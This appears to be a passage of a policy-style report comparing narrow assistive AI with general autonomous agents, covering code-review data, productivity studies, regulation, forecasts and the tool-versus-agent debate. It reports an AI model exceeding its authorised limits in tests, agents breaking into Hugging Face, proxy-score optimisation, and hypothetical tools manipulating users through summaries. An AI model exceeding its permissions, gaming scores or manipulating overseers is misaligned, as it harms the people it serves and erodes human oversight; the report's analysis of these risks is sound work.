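Data from shared code gives a partly independent check. Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the main program. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. Throughout the period, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower.

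That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it came mainly from a few prolific people. Among the contributors they call fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents can't explain all of the difference. By the end, the researchers could find traces of AI in only 17% of pull requests, and AI probably did some of the work they counted as human.

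### Why software dominates

Software accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's study, and no other field made up more than a few percent. In Stein's collection of public agent tools, software and other computing work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads of the packages that contain them. Downloads overstate the lead somewhat, because programmers are the most likely to install tools this way. On a platform that recorded actual use, the share was about 80%.

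*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls software "somewhat the exception rather than the rule". A computer can test a program, and mistakes usually show up quickly, which makes agents easier to train and supervise. In law, a qualified person has to check the work. Success with coding agents is therefore weak evidence that similar agents would do well in a law firm.

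Stein also separated tools that work in one limited setting, such as a ticket-search service, from general ones that can control a web browser or run any code. Limited tools made up 86% of those published, but general tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and nearly all of the downloaded general tools could change things as well as read them. This seems to conflict with the findings of Pan and colleagues, whose agents were tightly restricted. The difference is probably that Pan and colleagues asked about products with real users, while Stein's downloads may mostly come from developers trying tools out.

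Outside software, Stein found fast growth in payment tools, which could do serious harm. The number of public packages with these tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Use in medicine has been more cautious, and the tools there typically process images rather than authorise prescriptions.

### Whether use produces results

In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents who use AI at work said it had made them more productive. Only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before. Top executives made up about 44% of those who answered the productivity question, and their impressions may differ from those of their staff. People can also misjudge their own productivity. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster.

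*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a company's own records. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told engineers to use AI to double their accepted pull requests within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

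AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. This gave a smaller increase of 1.46 times at April 2026 levels of use. Two methods designed for people who adopt a tool at different times gave average effects below 20%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with practice, but nobody assigned the tools at random, so the size of the gain remains uncertain.

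Developers don't seem to have met the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and bug fixes and new features increased faster than routine maintenance. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the gain was concentrated in newer code. In projects started before 2022, it was about 12% and could have been due to chance.

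The increase also came with less human review at the company. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but this measure would miss faults that nobody had noticed.

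This company was unusually favourable to AI and set no limits on its use, so most others will probably gain less. Its spending on Claude Code alone rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. A pull request is only an intermediate product, and customers may never benefit from it.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares three generations of coding tools in a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types, interactive agents write code alongside the person, and autonomous agents work on a task independently and return when they have finished. The researchers matched each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

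| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Most of the extra code did not lead to more finished software. Autocomplete increased releases by about 10% and interactive agents by about 20%, which together account for nearly all of the 30% total. Autonomous agents raised the number of commits further but seem to have added little to releases. They are the newest of the three, so their effect may still grow, but these results give little support to the idea that AI's productivity comes from removing supervision.

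Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. People still have to review, combine and release the code, and more code is of little use without more of that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. As an illustration, let X be the amount of code and H the human effort, with both starting at 1 and counting equally. Output is then

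Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If H stays the same, doubling X raises output by 21%, and multiplying X by ten raises it by 26%. No amount of extra code could raise output by more than 26%. The equal weights are invented, but any similar model has a ceiling until AI also takes over some of the human work.

The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 on most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data also leaves out software that companies build for themselves, so it could miss some of the benefit.

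### A month of experiments at Meta

Autonomy can be useful when the job is narrow and a computer can score the results. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes agents at Meta that improve the model that ranks its search suggestions, the list a user sees after tapping the search bar. The agents run on Claude Opus 4.8. In each round, they look for ideas, choose about seven changes, write the code and train a new version of the model for each change. They keep a change if its version beats an unchanged control run by more than the usual random variation.

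The agents completed 1,097 experiments in 31 days without needing a person to approve each one, and kept 325 changes. Some of the changes were designs that Meta's team had never tried. In a test on real users that lasted over a week, the final model increased the number of searches by 0.23%, with a margin of error of 0.15 percentage points. The increase is tiny for any one user, but the system handles more than a billion requests a day.

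People kept control of the most important decisions. Engineers chose the score, suggested directions when progress stalled, reviewed the final model and ran the test on users. An earlier version of the system optimized a different score, and its apparent gains did not reliably carry over to users until engineers changed the score. Even the final model the agents produced made the search page load more slowly, which their score did not penalize.

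All three authors work at Meta, and they did not compare the agents with engineers given the same computing budget, about 360,000 hours of processor time. Still, the case is a good example of a narrow, autonomous system that does useful work. It had two advantages that an agent negotiating with suppliers would lack: a failed experiment wasted only computing time, and a person decided what reached users at large.

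### What the EU AI Act exempts

European law favours narrow assistive systems more explicitly than most rules do. The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those for listed uses in areas such as hiring, education, public benefits and policing. Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing decisions. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

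- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a document.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. A school could use such a system to check whether a teacher had marked unusually harshly.
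- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating the documents that an official will read.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, that is, uses personal data to evaluate aspects such as their behaviour, reliability or performance at work. Software that scores job applicants therefore could not qualify, though software that files their applications by vacancy could. The Dutch childcare model probably would not have qualified either, because it scored people for risk, even if it could be described as preparing cases for an official to check.

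A company that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before it sells the system. The exemption depends on what the system is for, so a restricted application of a general model can qualify. Relins and Birks, who want to classify police tools by the underlying model, would presumably consider this too lenient. A narrow system that makes the decision itself does not qualify, however reliable it is.

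The exemption has little practical effect for now because the duties it removes do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

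### Medical AI with and without a doctor

American rules also make it easier to sell software that leaves the decision to a doctor. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device. Among other conditions, it must not analyse medical images, and the doctor must be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations.

Software that reads scans needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most developers get it by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This favours products like the existing ones, which mark or measure something for a specialist. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,000 entries by 2025, most of them in radiology. Clearance usually doesn't require a trial showing that patients do better, so the number of entries is better evidence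 of what companies can sell than of what works.

The FDA has also allowed AI to interpret medical images without a specialist. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and indicates whether a general clinic should refer the patient. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested it in a trial that enrolled 900 patients. It detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 91% of the others. The system makes one decision about one disease, and its developers could measure its errors in advance. Such a trial would be much harder to run for a general medical chatbot.

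Utah has gone further with a pilot that began in January 2026. The state relaxed its rules to let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system can act alone. It can't start a new treatment or renew controlled substances, so the pilot is a test of narrow autonomy. Renewals are a sensible place to begin because a doctor has already chosen the drug, although the patient's health may have changed since then.

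### General models that developers held back

Developers limited several general models in 2026, mostly because of their capabilities rather than how much supervision they had. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities under its safety framework. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. The public version is still a general system but refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI planned to give the full capabilities only to a small group of testers.

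The decision about the next version concerned autonomy more directly. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. The decision held back that version but not the whole line, as Epoch AI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its own staff's work.

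Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access. Mark Zuckerberg said the same month that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, though he implied that the industry did not need to slow down. Companies can also launch gradually for commercial reasons, such as a shortage of computing power, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason mattered.

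The companies made these decisions themselves and can reverse them. The decisions also made little difference to a business that wanted an agent for ordinary office work, because it could keep using the models already on sale.

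## What forecasts say about each kind

Most published AI forecasts are about general systems. A wholesaler that wants to know when software will reliably pay its suppliers will find very little, while several forecasts give dates for the automation of AI research. Forecasters mostly get such dates by extending trends in what AI can do, asking panels of experts, or studying how earlier technologies spread. The dates sometimes differ by decades, partly because the forecasters are predicting different things.

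### Extending a trend

The AI Futures Project is a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. Much of its work concerns the "automated coder", which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple way to estimate the date. It starts from "uplift", the number of times faster that engineers work with AI than without it, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is u now and has to reach U, and the doubling time is D, the wait is

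D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. On those estimates, an automated coder is a little over four doublings, or 21 months, away and would arrive in May 2028.

Nobody has measured current uplift well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, based on a METR study, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April. Starting from 1.04 would move the date to spring 2030, and starting from 4 would move it to autumn 2027. These dates are only about two and a half years apart because the formula depends on the logarithm of uplift. The doubling time matters more. If it were ten months, Kokotajlo's wait would double to three and a half years.

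The group also extrapolated time horizons and AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the same people chose the inputs each time and acknowledge that they may have leaned towards the answers they already believed. They also admit that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough.

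A trend in test results is weak evidence about work that the tests leave out. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made this objection in May 2025 to people who treated METR's time horizons as proof that AI would replace most remote workers within five years. The AI Futures Project also assumes that development goes as fast as technically feasible. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, so these dates are better read as the earliest likely ones than as predictions.

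### Asking a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, people in the industry, economists, policy researchers, and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the project.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

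It would be easy to report this as an even chance of AGI by 2050, but the date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives only about a 40% chance by 2050. (This is approximate, since the two medians may come from different people.)

A panel's answers also depend on how the organisers word the questions. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises an earlier question about progress by 2030, whose slowest scenario already described something close to AGI. Respondents who expected much less had no suitable option. Panels can draw on knowledge that no trend line captures, but a median doesn't show the respondents' reasons, so a reader can't easily tell which new evidence should change it.

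### The current forecasts

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, has two well-known questions about general AI. The "weakly general" one requires a single system that can pass a set of language and mathematics tests and learn an old video game. The harder one's requirements include passing a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell the system from a person, and assembling a model car. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI reports strong progress towards its target of an AI researcher by March 2028.

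Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the newest forecasts in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post from the AI Futures Project. They moved their dates earlier after METR published evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They now focus on a "superhuman AI researcher", which they define roughly as AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI.

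| Forecaster | Date made | What it predicts | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | April 2026; slightly earlier in August | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 | Development as fast as technically feasible (stated in August) |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
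| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI: beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost | Median of 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | 80% success on software tasks that take an expert eight hours | Median of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters, 2037 for the public | None stated |
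| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | None stated |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None stated |
| OpenAI | 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A company target |

Lifland's group and the expert panel disagree by more than 20 years about broadly similar abilities. Their different conditions and definitions explain part of the gap, but a large disagreement remains. The panel also answered before METR's November report. Other people who expect fast progress are more cautious than Lifland's group. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

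None of these forecasts concerns a narrow assistive system. The closest is from an earlier survey of the same expert panel. Aigazine, an AI news site, reports that the experts expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, up from 4.1%. The site also describes these as hours that AI will "handle", which could mean something quite different. An hour in which a lawyer asks a chatbot one question counts as assisted, and so might an hour in which an agent works alone, so we can infer little from the forecast about how much work people will supervise.

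### Adoption as the limit

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their forecast on adoption. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that AI's large economic effects will take decades, as electricity's did. They distinguish three stages: inventing methods such as language models, turning them into products, and getting people to adopt the products. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, and a better model directly speeds up only the first.

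The newsletter AI as Normal Technology lists what has to happen after someone builds a capable model. Companies have to develop useful products, train their workers and reorganise, and somebody has to establish the laws and norms that allow adoption. Safety requirements add delays in high-stakes work. A hospital may have to wait for a regulator to clear a diagnostic system and for a trial to show that it helps patients. However capable the model is, the trial has to run long enough to see whether patients recover or relapse.

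Narayanan restated the argument in a July 2026 talk at a machine learning conference in Seoul, published on AI as Normal Technology under the title *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He added a fourth stage, adaptation, in which organisations restructure around the technology. He thinks this takes decades and has barely begun even in software engineering.

Narayanan's example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove all its machines through belts and gears. Owners first tried replacing the engine with an electric power source and changing nothing else, which didn't work well. It took 40 years to develop a better arrangement, with machines placed along an assembly line and power delivered wherever it was needed. That also required new ways of training and hiring workers. Narayanan expects companies that treat AI agents as "drop-in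 replacements" for employees to run into the same problem.

The comparison with electricity is reasonable, but AI doesn't need new wiring, and people can reach it through computers they already own. Early adoption may go much faster as a result, while reorganisation stays slow. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no probabilities, which makes their forecast hard to score. They expect people to spend a growing share of their jobs controlling AI. This is one of the few forecasts about supervision, but it has no date or percentage.

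Slow adoption is also less reassuring about accidents than about jobs, because a dangerous system can do damage long before ordinary companies have reorganised around it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, ran mostly on a model that OpenAI had not released.

Narayanan says his framework holds unless some discontinuity makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. His main example is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one. Even then, he doubts that anything a company achieves in its laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

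In September, Narayanan applied this view to a chart in which Anthropic showed how much of its research AI had automated. He expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would keep the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise but essential, and would remain a bottleneck. He thinks this is good for safety because it gives people regular chances to intervene. He thinks the real danger is a closed loop with no people in it, and that regulators should target that.

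### Whether AI can speed up its own development

The opposing argument is that a feedback loop in AI research could shorten many of these delays. METR (2025) cites economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. The resulting systems might also build the missing products, rewrite a company's old software and train its staff. New companies could organise themselves around AI from the start, as later factories did with electricity. Courts and clinical trials would be much harder to speed up.

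The best evidence so far is from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The Indian Express reports that, since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

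METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further gains over the next year. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If models are improving only twice as fast, then those estimates are far too high, something else such as computing power for experiments is limiting the work, or both.

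There are several reasons to doubt the headline figure:

- Outsiders cannot check it properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), argued that publishing the details would help other companies go faster.
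- It depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's apparent acceleration came from catching up with its rivals.
- Spending has risen too. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This could be consistent with METR's finding about training compute if the extra money went on experiments and on running AI assistants.
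- The scores come mostly from tasks with clear answers. On OpenAI's own internal work, Naam found that the 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's tests implied.

Some kind of feedback loop probably exists at Anthropic, but nobody outside the company can be very confident about how strong it is. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, distinguishes "weak" from "strong" recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input into its own production, as iron tools are in making iron. He separately warns against letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no human oversight.

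So far, Anthropic seems to have the weak kind of feedback loop. People still direct the research, and most of the acceleration comes from using AI as a research assistant, though METR sees signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. The strongest evidence for a feedback loop therefore comes from general systems in a mostly assistive role. It does not show that removing supervision would speed up research, and it does not support the idea that narrow systems could produce the same gains.

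### Past forecasts that were too early

In 2016, Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019, he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither prediction came true. But Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, and by spring 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week across several cities.

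A 2016 prediction that driverless taxis would carry paying passengers somewhere by the end of 2020 would have been right. Musk was wrong about how soon cars could drive on almost any road and how soon large numbers of people would use them. Waymo succeeded by limiting its cars to areas it had mapped and tested.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and need more. By 2025, the Mayo Clinic had increased its radiology staff by 55%. That year, Hinton told The New York Times that he had been thinking only of image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

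Hinton had a point about image analysis. In one breast-screening trial, AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists did. But his advice to stop training radiologists was bad because it extended a forecast about one task to the entire profession. Radiologists also consult other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for decisions.

### Past forecasts that were too late

Forecasters have underestimated AI's progress on tests. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad when it did, in July 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

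The panel's spring 2026 survey also became outdated quickly. When it began on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, slightly less than Naam's figure for the same model.

Even people known for expecting rapid progress underestimated the acceleration at Anthropic. In August, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face attack, had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

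The same forecasters can predict too slow a pace for one quantity and too fast a pace for another. In August, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed predicted in *AI 2027*. It had also expected China to consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. Naam calculates that the real tasks AI can complete are less than 1/100 as long as the scenario predicted.

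Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly anticipated chatbots that write out their reasoning and then act as agents, but that its political and cultural predictions mostly failed. Nardo argues that politics and economics will increasingly determine what happens with AI, so a good record of predicting technical progress will be a weaker guide to the accuracy of future forecasts.

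These cases suggest trusting a forecast only for the quantity it predicts. Expert panels have recently underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise. Predictions that AI would replace drivers or radiologists were too early because forecasters underestimated unusual cases, the job's other tasks and the time institutions need to adapt. These errors concern different quantities, so they don't cancel out to make forecasts accurate overall.

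### A fair pair of forecasts

Comparing a forecast of AGI with last year's sales of radiology software cannot show which kind of AI is more feasible. A fair comparison would ask the same people for the probability of two outcomes that differ only in the scope of the system. Invoices make a suitable example, with illustrative thresholds:

- **Narrow system.** By 31 December 2029, at least 20% of American wholesalers with more than 50 employees will use a system that can only read invoices, orders and delivery records and schedule payments. It will process at least 90% of their supplier invoices. A clerk will approve no more than one payment in ten, and an independent audit will find errors in no more than one payment in 200.
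- **General system.** By 31 December 2029, at least 20% of the same wholesalers will use a general agent that can also send email, browse the web and operate the company's other software. It will process the same share of invoices, with the same limit on the clerk's approvals and the same result in the audit.

The difference between the two probabilities would show how much forecasters think scope matters for adoption. To test the effect of supervision, they could use the narrow system in both cases, with the clerk approving every payment in one and at most one in ten in the other. The audit should count fraudulent payments as errors even when the invoice looks correct, because a narrow system and a general one might differ most in how they handle the changed bank details.

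The 20% threshold depends on both whether a system can pass the audit and how many wholesalers adopt it. A system might pass at one wholesaler in 2027 and still be rare in 2029 because insurers, banks or managers don't trust it. Forecasters could therefore also estimate when the first wholesaler will meet the standard. Lifland and Narayanan might give similar dates for that but very different dates for the 20% threshold.

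## Whether assistive tools turn into autonomous agents

A wholesaler's payment software is a tool if a clerk approves every payment it proposes, and an agent if it pays the suppliers itself, even if the calculations are the same. Holden Karnofsky drew this distinction in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that wanted to build general AI with carefully designed goals. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant part.

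In Karnofsky's description, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool presents it to the user, along with its likely effects and the other options that scored well.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can ask for another. He saw no reason to expect such software to trick anyone, because it has no goal that depends on which route the user takes. Almost all software could run this way, so he expected general AI to do so by default. He thought such an AI would be extremely useful and far safer than an agent, because people could examine its reasoning before acting on it.

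The first version of ChatGPT partly supported Karnofsky's argument, since it was far more general than Google Maps but could only answer questions. But his argument relied on programmers being able to separate the calculation from the action, and that separation also makes a tool easy to convert into an agent. Within weeks of GPT-4's release in 2023, a developer published AutoGPT, a program that ran the model in a loop and carried out its suggestions. In Claude Code, users can make the conversion by changing one setting, and experienced users do so more often than beginners.

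### When people cannot judge the plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He thought presenting the plan was much harder than Karnofsky suggested. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a search through billions of possible move sequences. A more powerful AI might recommend a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure cancer. If nobody can follow the reasoning, the user has to trust the answer, and the user's approval adds little protection.

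Developers could tell the AI to propose only plans that people understand, but then they need a way to score understanding. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a reader, somebody asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient gives up hope and commits suicide. The answer gets a perfect score because the prediction was accurate, the patient understood it, the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing.

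Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, raised a related problem in *Tools versus agents*. A very capable system's best plan would probably be a series of ordinary-looking steps, such as funding a laboratory and emailing a politician. Anyone judging the plan would depend on the AI's summary of where those steps lead, so writing an honest summary becomes nearly the whole safety problem. People can't solve it by comparing summaries, because they don't know what the underlying plans would do. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong added that the best plan will often use the AI itself, since it may be the most capable resource its owner has.

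These objections are strongest for plans that nobody can test in advance. People can often check an answer without understanding how a machine reached it. A laboratory can make a protein and measure whether it folds as predicted, but a government can't run a trial of a 30-year economic plan. Armstrong also grants that tools have one advantage. If a plan involved killing people one at a time, people following a tool's instructions would soon realise what they were doing and stop, whereas an agent could just start. He still worries about plans that nobody would want to stop until it was too late.

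Whether a tool has an incentive to manipulate its user depends on what its score measures. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argues that developers can score each option by what would happen if someone carried it out. Persuasive wording wouldn't raise that score, but it would raise the score of a system judged by what users do after reading its advice. Drexler warns that competition may still favour systems with appealing messages. Companies already do something similar when they train chatbots on users' approval.

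Yudkowsky also disputed that software naturally takes the form of a tool. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without asking anyone. He argued that software that shows people options seems typical because it is the part they see. In other software, programmers leave people out because human advice costs too much or adds too little.

### Why buyers might prefer agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would beat tools economically, because waiting for people slows tools down. He argued that agents would also become more intelligent than tools, because agents can choose what to learn from.

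The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can never make the process more than 1/h times as fast. For example, if a human supervisor takes up half of the time needed for a trading decision, improving the trading program can at most double the speed. Trading firms therefore involve few people in each decision, which makes failures hard to stop. In 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes.

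Gwern adds that people can become the weakest part of a team as well as the slowest. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, people mostly picked from moves that the computer suggested. From about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponent had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments, where adding a person to a stronger AI lowered performance.

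Buyers also tend to want results rather than advice. A passenger wants to get to the airport, and Google Maps only shows how to drive there. The fact that people pay for Waymo rides supports Gwern on this point, as does the growth of coding agents.

There is better evidence for the pressure towards autonomy that Gwern described than for the outcome he predicted. He expected buyers to systematically prefer agents unless the agents were considerably worse, but most agents in commercial use still stop and wait for a person after a few steps. Autonomous coding agents also seem to have produced few extra software releases, as Amdahl's law would predict when people still have to review the code. This gives companies a reason to automate the review too, and the company that He and colleagues studied has begun to do so.

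Gwern conceded that laws and the fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, which makes his argument hard to refute and not much use for predicting when agents will be adopted. Drexler expects the pressure to hand over some decisions to be weak however good AI becomes. A missile-defence system may have seconds to respond, but a government deciding whether to sign a treaty has months. The stakes are also higher for the treaty, and people can evaluate the AI's advice before acting on it.

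### Whether agents learn better

Gwern's second argument is that a system learns faster when it chooses its own data and actions. Suppose a chemical becomes toxic above some unknown dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams. A system that chooses each dose can start at 500 and halve the range every time, so it finds the threshold to within a milligram in ten tests. A system given only results for random doses would need about a thousand. Choosing matters even more for long sequences of actions. A set of random robot-arm movements might not contain a successful grip, so a system limited to that set would never learn to hold anything.

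AlphaGo is his best example. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only after it played against itself and found positions that were not in those games.

Karnofsky had already replied to a version of this argument. A tool can treat its data as fixed and recommend what to collect next, and a person can decide whether to collect it. This approach keeps much of the benefit when each experiment takes a week anyway, but it would be impractical for AlphaGo, which played millions of games.

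The development of language models since 2016 partly contradicts Gwern's argument. The models gained most of their breadth by predicting text that people had already written, without selecting their own training data. AlphaFold also became extremely good at predicting protein structures by learning from a fixed database. But reinforcement learning later brought language models large gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the results, which fits his argument well.

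Gwern also defines actions broadly. He includes attention, a mechanism that lets a network weight some parts of its input more than others. He was right about its value, since nearly every modern language model uses it, but attention doesn't give a model control over anything outside itself, such as a bank account. A model that learned by acting also doesn't have to be used autonomously. OpenAI's o3 practised on programming problems during training, but a company can still sell such a model as an assistant whose work a person reviews.

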